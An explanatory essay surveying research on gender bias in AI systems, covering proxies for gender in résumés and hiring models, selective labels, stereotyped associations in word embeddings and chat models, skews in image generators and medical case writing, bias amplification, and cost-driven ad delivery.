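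A real model would probably favor men even more than the managers did. If it can't distinguish the 20 qualified women the managers hired from the 30 they rejected, it gives all 50 a score of 0.4, and it gives each qualified man 0.8. If the company again hires 60 people, choosing those with the highest scores, it will hire all 50 qualified men and only 10 women.

### Why deleting gender may not help

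One repair is to remove gender from the data. In the example, this would work perfectly if nothing else on a résumé were related to gender. The managers hired 60 of the 100 qualified people, so the model would give every qualified person the same score, 0.6.

But suppose 25 of the 50 qualified women mention a women's club, and managers hired 10 of those 25, the same 40% as among the other women. Of the remaining 75 qualified people, 50 men and 25 women, managers hired 50. The model now gives club members a score of 0.4 and everybody else 0.67. It has no data on gender, and women who leave the club off their résumés avoid the penalty. Lenders that leave gender out of their models can have the same problem.

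Parasurama and Sedoc measured how well an applicant's gender can be guessed from a real résumé. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender. Women and men tend to apply for different jobs, which would make guessing too easy, so the researchers matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had the same level of degree and field of study, similar skills and roughly equal experience. They then trained models to guess gender from the résumés and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

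A simple model that looked at which words appeared scored 0.85 on the full text. It scored 0.78 without names, email addresses and links, and 0.75 without words such as "salesman" and "waitress". Removing hobbies as well made almost no difference. A neural network that also used context scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés.

Some of the remaining clues are easy to understand. "Wellesley", a women's college, pointed to a woman, as did "ballet" and the words "grace" and "hopper", presumably from the name of a well-known conference for women in computing. "Eagle", "scout" and "sergeant" pointed to a man. Among the Greek letters that American fraternities and sororities use in their names, "psi", "chi" and "tau" pointed to a man, and "gamma", "omega" and "zeta" to a woman. Other clues are habits of writing. Men more often used the words "founded" and "overhauled", and women more often used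 "organized" and "volunteered".

Gaps in employment can be another clue to an applicant's gender, because women still do most of the caregiving, as the magazine Entrepreneur notes. According to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2021), half of US companies filter out applicants who have been out of work for more than six months, now or in the past. People wrote those filters as fixed rules, but a model trained on the resulting decisions could learn to penalise gaps without being given a rule. Clues are even harder to remove from video interviews, where a person's voice and appearance can both act as proxies for gender, as Fabris and colleagues point out.

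Recommendation letters also contain clues to an applicant's gender, though much weaker ones than résumés do. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* examined letters for applicants to a medical training programme. After the researchers had given every applicant a female name and pronouns, models still guessed the applicant's gender correctly 63% of the time. Removing the words that gave the strongest clues lowered this only to 60%.

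Writing software can even add clues to gender that the applicant didn't supply. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous profiles of real job seekers and paired each with 40 names, half of them women's. They had several language models write a German résumé for every pair, then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. A simple classifier could still reliably identify the résumés written for women. The qualifications were identical, so the difference came from the models, which chose different gender-neutral words for women and men. The models were small or fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

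Deleting more words lowered the gender-guessing model's AUC to about 0.7 before Parasurama and Sedoc's screening model, which predicted who would get a callback, began to lose accuracy. Bringing the AUC close to chance required deleting the 40,000 features that most revealed gender. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers didn't retrain the gender-guessing model after each deletion, and a retrained one might have found other clues to gender.

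The loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret because callbacks are recruiters' decisions. If the recruiters favoured men, a model that can no longer identify men will predict callbacks less accurately, partly because it no longer reproduces the recruiters' bias.

### Diagnoses as labels

Medicine has the same problem when the label is a diagnosis and doctors diagnose women less often or later than men. Harrilal-Maharaj (2025), in *Gender Bias and Diagnostic Delays in Young Women*, reviews evidence that doctors often attribute young women's chest discomfort, fatigue or disturbed vision to stress or another harmless cause. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases*, which used a Spanish patient registry, found that women's odds of a delayed diagnosis were 1.25 times men's. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* found that women in southern Italy were also diagnosed later, and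 cites similar results for tuberculosis and inflammatory bowel disease.

In *Delay in diagnosis of muscle disorders*, among patients who first saw a doctor other than a neurologist, women waited an average of 7.2 years for a diagnosis and men waited 3.2 years. If equal numbers of women and men with such a disorder first saw a doctor each year and waited this long, there would be more than twice as many undiagnosed women as undiagnosed men at any moment. The records would show all of these patients as having symptoms but not the disease, so a model trained on them would learn that the same symptoms are less likely to indicate the disease in a woman.

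Late diagnosis could also distort what the model learns from women who have the label. *Sex-Based Disparities in Clinical Burden and Diagnostic Delay in COPD* found that women with this lung disease had worse airflow than men at diagnosis. A model might then learn to require worse airflow in a woman than in a man before flagging her as ill. These effects on a model are inferred from the documented delays.

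This pattern doesn't hold for every disease. Most of the bone cancer studies reviewed in *Delay in Diagnosis and Treatment of Bone Sarcoma* found no clear difference between the sexes, and one found that girls were diagnosed sooner than boys. Developers therefore have to check each disease separately. A delayed diagnosis is also easier to correct in the data than one that is never made, because developers can wait a few years and then correct the earlier records.

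### Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed

The example of the 40 men and 20 women assumed that somebody knew who was qualified. A real company finds out how people perform only if it hires them, so it never learns how the 30 qualified women it turned down would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. Courts want to predict whether a defendant will come back for trial, but a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can't miss it.

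Giving extra weight to the few women who were accepted doesn't help when managers always reject a certain kind of applicant, because those applicants have no outcomes to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections for an unrepresentative sample often fail in this situation. The problem is still open. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses cases in which the decision-maker saw information that is missing from the records. In those cases, researchers can generally narrow down how an algorithm compares with the decision-maker, but can't determine it exactly.

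*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes three ways that developers of hiring software handle the missing outcomes. Some predict the recruiter's decision for all applicants. Some predict who will succeed but count everyone recruiters rejected as a failure. Others, including Li and colleagues, train only on people who got through and whose outcomes are known.

The choice of training data and prediction target can reverse the direction of the bias. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that a model trained to predict the human decision inherits the decision-maker's bias, and that counting rejected people as failures can have the same result. But a model trained only on people who were accepted can favour the group that the decision-maker was biased against.

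To see why, take women and men with identical résumés who also differ in some merit that only the interviewer notices, spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups. A biased interviewer hires men who score above 4 and women who score above 8. The hired men average 7 and the hired women 9. If this merit determines how well people do the job, a model that sees only résumés and later performance will conclude that women with this résumé are better, although the true average is 5 for both. In general, the model learns

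μ + E[U | U ≥ T]

where μ is the true average for people with that résumé, U is how far a person's unrecorded merit lies above or below it, and T is the bar that the interviewer sets. A higher bar for women raises the second term.

Rambachan and Roth's main example is race in police searches, but they also apply their argument to hiring. The argument requires a decision-maker who holds one group to a different standard and who uses relevant information missing from the data. It also requires an unbiased measure of the outcome, which is the hardest condition to meet in the workplace. A company might measure the outcome by performance reviews instead of by who was hired, but Fabris and colleagues cite evidence that stereotypes can bias supervisors' reviews against women.

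Li and colleagues tested the approach on almost 89,000 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. They trained their standard model on past interviewees to predict which applicants the company would hire if it interviewed them. Women were 34% of the applicants recruiters chose to interview and 41% of those the model chose. Women's share also rose when the researchers hid gender, race and ethnicity from the model. But Black and Hispanic applicants' share fell from 9.4% to 4.2%, so the gain for women doesn't mean the method is fair in general.

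The gain for women probably isn't an example of Rambachan and Roth's reversal. Women's share of interviews was close to their share of applicants, and the researchers found no sign that recruiters were using helpful information missing from the data. It's also a gain by the company's own standard, since managers decided whom to hire.

A second model gave extra points to applicants for whom its predictions were uncertain, so that the company could learn from interviewing them. These interviews address selective labels directly, because they produce outcomes for people the company used to overlook. Women made up 38% of the model's picks, and Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3%. The researchers estimated that the company would hire 27% of the people this model picked and 32% of those the standard model picked, compared with 10% of the recruiters' picks. These estimates rely partly on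 similar applicants who were interviewed, because many of the people the models picked had not been.

### When a model is fairer than the people it learned from

A model can also improve on biased recruiters if their decisions were inconsistent. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that random variation in those decisions works like an accidental experiment. A recruiter who usually rejects a certain kind of candidate will occasionally interview one, perhaps because of a good mood, and if those candidates do well, a model can learn from their success.

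Applied to gender, Cowgill's model has a recruiter who repeatedly chooses whether to interview a woman or a man, and picks the woman in a share *q* of cases. The woman would pass the interview with probability p_w and the man with probability p_m. The data show only who received an offer, so the algorithm compares q × p_w with (1 − q) × p_m and always picks the candidate with the larger value.

Suppose the women are much stronger, with p_w = 0.6 and p_m = 0.3. If recruiters pick the woman 40% of the time, the algorithm compares 0.24 with 0.18 and picks her every time. If they pick her only 20% of the time, it compares 0.12 with 0.24 and never picks her, so it does worse than the recruiters.

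This mechanism therefore helps overlooked candidates only if they are better than the favoured ones by enough to outweigh how seldom recruiters chose them. If the women are only as good as the men (p_w equals p_m), the algorithm picks the man whenever *q* is below a half, however erratic the recruiters are. Cowgill shows that if interviewers also mark women down severely enough, no amount of inconsistency in selection will correct the result.

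Cowgill tested the theory at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several years of applications to predict who would receive an offer. For the training, the company labeled an applicant a failure if recruiters had rejected them. The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 got an interview automatically, and the other half went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

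Candidates whom the algorithm selected but recruiters would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than candidates whom both had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept. Once hired, they wrote more code. Cowgill attributes the gains to unconventional candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently in the past, and lists women among them, but doesn't say how much women gained.

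This is unusually strong evidence that a model trained on human decisions can beat the people who made them, because chance determined who got the automatic interviews. It is weaker evidence about gender, because it covers one job at one company and Cowgill warns that bias by race or gender may be too consistent for an algorithm to learn to correct.

### Examining a model and examining a manager

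The experiment is also relevant to judging a tool like Amazon's. Cowgill points out that a model can penalise a characteristic and still help the people who have it, if recruiters penalised them more. The penalty on "women's" was a fault, but we can't tell from it whether the tool would have chosen fewer women than Amazon's recruiters did. Finding out would have required giving both the same résumés.

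Such comparisons are easier to make with software. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) accept that algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination, but argue that people have to specify an algorithm far more exactly than a human decision. Someone has to choose the label, the features and the cut-off, and an investigator can question each choice. The investigator can also delete "women's" from a résumé and run it again to see whether the score changes, as researchers now do with language models that act as recruiters. A manager who has already read the résumé can't judge it afresh, and may not know why she rejected it.

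The advantage depends on access. Amazon's staff found the bias in 2015, but the public learned of it three years later, and only because insiders talked to a reporter. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be very hard, since applicants might never know the employer had used it. Even an investigator with full access to the model and its training data would not know how rejected applicants would have done. To find out, the company would have to interview or hire some applicants it would normally turn down.

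## Stereotypes in text and images, and how training exaggerates them

Language models learn to link jobs with genders because people write about women and men in different contexts. This happens even though, unlike hiring models, they learn mostly from text that doesn't record decisions about particular people, and their pretraining task is to predict the next word.

Suppose that in a large collection of text, "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" nine times as often as by "he". Training rewards a model for matching these frequencies, so it learns to give "she" nine times the probability of "he". This can happen even if every sentence in the collection is true and none says that nurses are women.

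### Measuring associations between words

Researchers first measured these associations in word embeddings, simpler models that became popular from 2013. An embedding represents each word as a vector, often a list of about 300 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

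Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used cosines to define an association score. Their final version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, came out in 2017. For a word *w*, a set A of female words and a set B of male words, the score is

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

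where the first mean covers every word *a* in A and the second covers every word *b* in B. To take invented numbers, suppose "nurse" has a cosine of 0.60 with "she" and 0.50 with "woman", but only 0.35 with "he" and 0.25 with "man". Its score is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, so it leans female. If "engineer" averages 0.22 with the female words and 0.38 with the male ones, its score is −0.16.

To test a whole stereotype, the researchers scored eight male and eight female first names by how much closer they were to career words, such as "salary", than to family words, such as "wedding". They then divided the difference between the male and female averages by the standard deviation of all 16 scores. The result, which can't exceed 2, was 1.81 in an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, with the men's names closer to careers. Female words were also closer to the arts than to mathematics (1.06)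 or science (1.24).

Psychologists had already found the same associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly someone pairs words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the effect sizes, because the Implicit Association Test measures variation between people, while their test measures variation between words.

The scores for 50 occupation words also correlated closely with women's share of those jobs in US statistics (0.90). Much of what the embedding had learned about jobs was therefore accurate, which makes this a case of historical bias. But the correlation can't show whether the embedding exaggerated the differences, because it would still be 0.90 if every association were twice as strong.

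In a word embedding, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so a program can complete analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2016 that this arithmetic completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They also devised a way to remove such associations from the vectors.

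### Chat models that pass direct questions

Post-training teaches chat models to avoid openly sexist answers, so asking them directly about women's abilities reveals little. Bai and colleagues therefore devised a word-association test in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). The prompt contains two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a shuffled list of career and family words. The model must write one of the names after each word.

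The score is the share of career words the model assigns to the man's name, plus the share of family words it assigns to the woman's, minus 1. If a model assigns seven of eight career words to Ben and six of eight family words to Julia, it scores 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. Random answers would average 0, and a model that followed the stereotype every time would score 1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes, four of them about gender. Most models that passed tests with direct questions still produced sexist and racist pairings, according to *Could you be wrong* (2025). *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar contrast in seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. None showed bias when researchers asked about it outright, but in an association test most tended to attach negative words to "transgender" and positive words to "cisgender"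 (not transgender), in both English and Spanish.

These results are good evidence that post-training does not remove the associations. They are weaker evidence of how strong the associations are, because the model has to choose one name for each word. A model that favours Ben for "office" by only 55% to 45% may write "Ben" every time, and if it has similarly slight stereotyped preferences for all the other words, it may get the maximum score.

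Models also do better when they can write more than a list of pairs. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that having models write out their reasoning before answering reduced the measured bias in some cases but not in others. In an example from *Could you be wrong*, ChatGPT made stereotyped pairings, then immediately pointed out the bias when the researcher asked whether it could be wrong.

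### Online pictures are more skewed than online text

Image models learn from pictures on the web, which are more skewed by gender than text on the web. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", in August 2020. They hired 6,392 people to label the gender of the faces. For text, they measured how close each category was to female and male words in a word embedding trained on Google News.

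The researchers put both measures on a scale from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male). The average was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text. Gender associations were also stronger in images for both typically female and typically male categories. The image measure is a share of faces and the text measure is a distance between vectors, so the exact ratio between them means little. However, the researchers got similar results when they rescaled the text measure in other ways.

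For the 685 occupations that the researchers could match to US labour statistics, the average was 0.15 in images and 0.08 in the statistics, which means that men made up 57.5% of the faces and 54% of the workers in an average occupation. The average in the news text was 0, so the text made these occupations look less male than they are.

The researchers then tested whether the pictures affect people who see them. They recruited 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. Participants looked up 22 occupations on either Google Images or Google News and rated how strongly they associated each one with women or men. A control group instead searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars.

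People who had searched for images gave stronger gender ratings than the other two groups, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (one gender only). Reading news text made no difference compared with the control group. The average effect was small, but it was much larger for some jobs. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 among people who had read text and −0.62 among those who had looked at images.

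The image group also showed more bias than the control group on an Implicit Association Test of how strongly people link men with science, both straight after the task and three days later. The image and text groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree on the first test, and Guilbeault and colleagues call these results only suggestive. The ratings are more reliable evidence, and they fit the older experiment with manipulated search results, in which pictures also shifted people's estimates slightly.

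### Women shown as younger than men

A dataset could contain equal numbers of women and men and still portray them differently. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and found that the women were younger than the men on every platform. US census data show no clear age difference between working women and men.

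Makeup and photo filters can't explain all of this. For celebrities with known birth dates, the researchers could calculate their true age in each picture. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. The same pattern appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, categories associated with men tended to be associated with older people too, with a correlation of 0.87, and eight other language models gave similar results.

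The age gap in pictures was slightly larger for occupations with higher status and pay, with correlations of about 0.1. The census comparison is rougher than the one for gender because the researchers had ages by gender only for whole industries. Even so, women in both production and services were older than men in every census year examined, but younger than men in Google's pictures.

In another search experiment, which 459 people finished, participants found a picture for each occupation and then estimated the average age of the people who do it. Those who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years younger than those who had uploaded one of a man. That difference overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose them and may already have had a young woman in mind. People in the control group, who saw no pictures of workers, also guessed about two years younger for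 jobs they thought of as women's. Looking at pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is a better estimate of their effect.

Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT write 34,560 CVs, using GPT-4o mini in June 2024. They asked for 20 CVs in each of 54 occupations for each of 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The women in these CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. The women were also younger when the model chose the applicant's name and gender.

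In the second stage, the same model rated the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and older men got the highest. Each year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

The writing stage is the stronger evidence, because only the name differed between prompts. In the rating stage the CVs themselves differed, and a fair recruiter might also prefer an applicant with more experience. Together, though, the two stages show how a stereotype can lower women's scores without anyone marking them down for being women, since the model writes shorter careers for women and then scores shorter careers lower.

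Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* reports that tracing the exact source of this pattern in ChatGPT is nearly impossible because AI companies keep their training methods secret.

### Simulated heart patients

Medical teachers have begun to use language models to write practice cases. If a model nearly always makes the heart patient a man, students could learn to expect heart patients to be men. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write short cases for each of 15 heart and blood-vessel conditions. They ran ten wordings of the request 100 times each, which gave 1,000 cases per condition from each model. They then compared the patients' gender with US prevalence data.

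GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. For example, 90% of its heart-failure patients were men, compared with about 50% of real patients. GPT-4o, the newer model, over-represented men in 11 conditions and women in the other four, by averages of 19 and 17 points. Its errors were smaller and less one-sided, but 93% of its heart-attack patients were men, compared with about 61% in reality. If doctors miss more heart disease in women than in men, the true gaps are larger than the measured ones.

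Other language models have the same fault. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven open models on writing patient records for 20 diseases. Several got the gender balance significantly wrong for every disease except prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Two smaller models appeared less biased, mainly because many of their records were invalid.

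Krieger and colleagues also ran a swap test, which changes only the gender in an input and compares the outputs. They took the notes of 50 real patients from one hospital's database and made a female and a male version of each. GPT-4o listed the ten most likely diagnoses for each version 100 times. The researchers recorded where the correct diagnosis ranked in each list.

For 39 of the 50 patients, changing the gender made no significant difference. The correct diagnosis ranked lower for the woman in eight cases and lower for the man in three. Most of these differences were tiny. Coronary artery disease, for example, had an average rank of 3.06 for the woman and 3.03 for the man. One type of heart attack had an average rank worse than tenth for both, which presumably means the model usually left it off the list.

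The largest gap was in a case of abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, which had an average rank of 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man. This condition is much more common in men, so some difference may be justified. A difference is harder to justify for anxiety or panic disorder, which GPT-4o ranked higher for the woman in four of the 11 cases with a significant difference, although the notes described the same symptoms. Doctors often mistake heart disease in women for anxiety, so the model may have learned this error from medical writing.

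An earlier study of GPT-4 by Zack and colleagues used standard written cases and found no consistent difference in accuracy between women and men. Krieger and colleagues studied 50 patients from one hospital, so they treat their result as a hypothesis for others to test.

### How 70% becomes 100%

Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed by gender than its training data, so measuring it requires access to both. The heart-failure patients GPT-4 described were men far more often than real patients are, but this doesn't prove amplification, because the medical texts in its training data may also describe mostly men.

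The simplest cause of amplification is that training rewards correct guesses. Suppose a model has to label the gender of cooks in pictures, 70% of the cooks in its training data are women, and some pictures give no other clue. If the model labels a random 70% of those pictures "woman" and the rest "man", it will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it labels all of them "woman", it will be right 70% of the time. The most accurate strategy is therefore to label 100% of these cooks as women, although women make up only 70% of the cooks in the training data.

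Weak clues don't necessarily prevent this. Suppose 30% of 700 female cooks and 60% of 300 male cooks have short hair. Short hair is twice as common among the men, but more women have it (210 versus 180). "Woman" is still the better guess for a short-haired cook, so a model that sees only hair length will label all 300 men as women.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured amplification in real models. One model learned to identify activities, and the people doing them, from a collection of pictures called imSitu. The study used about 60,000 of these pictures, covering 212 activities. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but when the model identified cooking in new pictures, it labelled the cook as a woman 84% of the time. The figure stayed below 100% because most pictures give clues to the person's gender.

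The average amplification was 5 percentage points across all activities, and 7.2 points for those in which one gender made up at least 70% of the training examples. For "tuning", men's share rose from 88% in the training data to 100% in the model's predictions. But the model amplified the skew for only 46% of activities, so cooking is not a typical example. In a second task, recognising objects such as kitchen utensils, the average amplification was 3.6 points.

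Zhao and colleagues also forced the predictions as a whole to stay near the training proportions. This removed 40% to 48% of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy, so the extra skew had contributed very little to the models' performance.

Programs that generate text usually choose words partly at random, so they don't always give the most likely answer. They can still amplify stereotypes because of a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of *T*, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.7, the setting in both the CV and heart studies, a 70% chance of "woman" and a 30% chance of "man" become 77% and 23%.

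Temperature can explain only a small part of the skew in the heart cases. If a single word settles the patient's gender, GPT-4 must have given "man" a probability of about 82% before temperature was applied to produce 90% men at that setting. The gap between 82% and the true figure of about 50% must come from its training or the wording of the request.

### The dispute over image generators

An image generator should be less likely to amplify stereotypes than a model that labels pictures, because it isn't scored on guessing one correct answer. If it copied its training data exactly, it would draw women in 70% of its pictures of cooks. Several studies had reported strong amplification in image generators, but Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) argue in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that much of it comes from an unfair comparison.

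They studied Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator whose training pictures and captions were public. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. They measured amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those the model drew, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points.

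The prompts never mentioned gender, but on average about 60% of the training captions did. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Suppose the training data contain 200 female and 800 male mechanics. Removing every caption that mentions gender leaves 64 women and 560 men, so the share of women falls from 20% to about 10%. A generator that learned perfectly from the remaining captions, such as "a photo of a mechanic", would draw about 10% women. The usual comparison, with all the mechanics in the training data, would count this as 10 points of amplification.

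The real data on engineers fit this explanation. Among training pictures whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. The table shows how the average amplification fell as the researchers made the comparison fairer.

| What the researchers compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard prompts with all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
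| Standard prompts with captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Standard prompts with the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Standard prompts with similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
| Prompts copied word for word from the captions | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification in normal use because some copied captions specify gender, as in "female mechanic", and the model only has to follow them. With copied captions that didn't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points. The 4.35 points that remained with ordinary prompts may be real amplification or the result of subtler differences in wording. The researchers also left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training pictures and the other in the generated ones, so their averages don't cover reversals.

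Differences in wording therefore explain about two-thirds of the amplification that the standard method finds in this model. Whatever the cause, someone who asks for a picture of an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten, but the cause affects the choice of fix. If captions are responsible, developers could rewrite them to resemble people's requests, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. Outsiders can't check whether captions are responsible when a generator's training data are secret.

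### Newer image generators

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find large skews and no steady improvement from one model to the next. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* used each model to generate 50 pictures for each of 30 professions, and found that none was clearly better than the others at drawing equal numbers of women and men.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations and 8,000 pictures. Software classified 76.4% of the people as men overall, with 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for SD 3 Medium. The difference between versions 1.5 and 2.1 was not statistically significant.

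Even in ten occupations that have historically employed mostly women, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of those in SDXL's pictures. Women are 48% of scientists but 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the model. SD 3 Medium did much better on the mostly female occupations, with men in 45% of the pictures, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier models.

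Gupta and Brown call the gap between the pictures and the US workforce "amplification". Unlike Seshadri and colleagues' measure, this gap includes any skew already in the training pictures. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because the researchers generated all the pictures at 512 × 512 pixels, half the width and height that SDXL and SD 3 Medium were designed for. The newest of the four models, SD 3 Medium, dates from 2024.

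Gupta and Brown also tested a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-image-1, on five occupations. About 69% of its pictures showed men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. This doesn't prove that GPT-image-1 is fairer in general. They made only 20 pictures of each occupation, and they chose the five that the other models had stereotyped most, so a different model would be likely to look better on them.

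The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, asked Midjourney, another commercial generator, for two pictures of each of 67 occupations, one from the occupation's name and one from a description of the work. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures made from names and 65.7% of those made from descriptions. The gender differed between the two pictures for 15 occupations. In 13 of these, the name produced a man and the description produced a woman, which is unlikely to be chance.

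With only one picture per prompt, these figures can't show how often Midjourney draws a woman for any particular job. The descriptions may also differ in meaning from the job titles. For "doctor", Kamali and colleagues give the example "someone who helps people in hospital", which fits a nurse just as well.

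## Optimising for efficiency, cost and profit

Even with accurate records of enough women, a system can still show gender bias if its objective rewards unequal treatment. A computer can't optimise for a goal as vague as "find good staff", so somebody has to choose a number to represent it. An employer could use job offers, performance scores, the months before people quit or the cost of each application, and each measure would favour somewhat different people.

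Suppose a company trains a model to predict how many days an employee will work in their first three years. Its attendance records are accurate and cover thousands of women and men. Two employees do equally good work, but one takes nine months of maternity leave and so works a quarter fewer days. A model trained on these records will tend to give lower scores to women of childbearing age, and its predictions of days worked may be excellent. More data wouldn't fix this; the company would have to measure something else, such as results per day worked.

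### The cheapest thousand views

Online advertising is the best-studied case, because the objective is often to get as much as possible for the money. Suppose an employer has $700 to spend on a job advert. Showing it to a woman costs $1.00 and showing it to a man costs $0.70, because other advertisers compete harder for women's attention. Software that maximises views will buy 1,000 views by men and none by women. An even split would cost $1.70 per pair and buy about 412 pairs, or 824 views, which is 176 fewer. The software doesn't need to know anyone's gender to do this, because it only has to buy the cheapest views.

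Optimising for clicks instead can reverse the result. If 5% of women and 3% of men who see the advert click on it, a click costs $20 from a woman and about $23.33 from a man. Spending the whole budget on women brings 35 clicks, against 30 from men. Clicks from women cost less whenever the ratio of women's click rate to men's is higher than the ratio of the prices of showing them the advert, which here is 1.00/0.70, or about 1.43.

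In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) report a field test of an advert promoting careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They intended the advert to reach women and men equally, but fewer women than men saw it. The researchers' explanation is that younger women are a prized audience and cost more to reach, so an algorithm that optimises cost-effectiveness lets other advertisers crowd out the careers advert. Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women can't explain the result.

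Real prices vary from person to person, so an advertiser rarely reaches only men. A small budget buys the cheapest views, and a larger one also has to buy more expensive ones. If views by women cost more, women's share of the audience should rise with the budget. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Discrimination through optimization* by running the same advert on Facebook with daily limits from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. When the advert was open to all adult users in the United States, the correlation between the budget and men's share was −0.88. An employer with little to spend may therefore reach fewer women without making any decision about gender.

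### How an auction chooses the advert

Price only partly determines who sees an advert. Each time Facebook has space to fill on somebody's screen, it holds an automatic auction among the adverts aimed at that person. The advertiser has already supplied the text and picture, described the audience, set a budget and chosen an objective, such as views, clicks or a later action like an application.

Facebook's software usually bids on the advertiser's behalf, within the budget. It may pass over an advertiser who has just reached the same person, and it is meant to spread the spending over time. The advert with the highest "total value" wins. According to the company's documentation, total value combines the bid, the estimated action rate, and the advert's quality and relevance. Ali and colleagues interpret the estimated action rate as how well users in general respond to the advert, and quality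 and relevance as how interesting this particular person is likely to find it.

Facebook's documentation doesn't give the exact calculation, but a simplified version shows how it can separate women from men:

total value = bid × action rate + relevance to this person

Suppose an advertiser bids $10 per click for a forestry jobs advert that 2% of users click on, which makes each viewing worth $0.20. The software then adds $0.15 for relevance when the user is a man and $0.05 when the user is a woman, for totals of $0.35 and $0.25. If a shoe advert is worth $0.30 for both, the man sees the forestry jobs and the woman sees the shoes. A modest difference in predicted interest has become an all-or-nothing difference in who sees the job advert, much as a model that labels pictures can label everyone as a woman when 70% are women.

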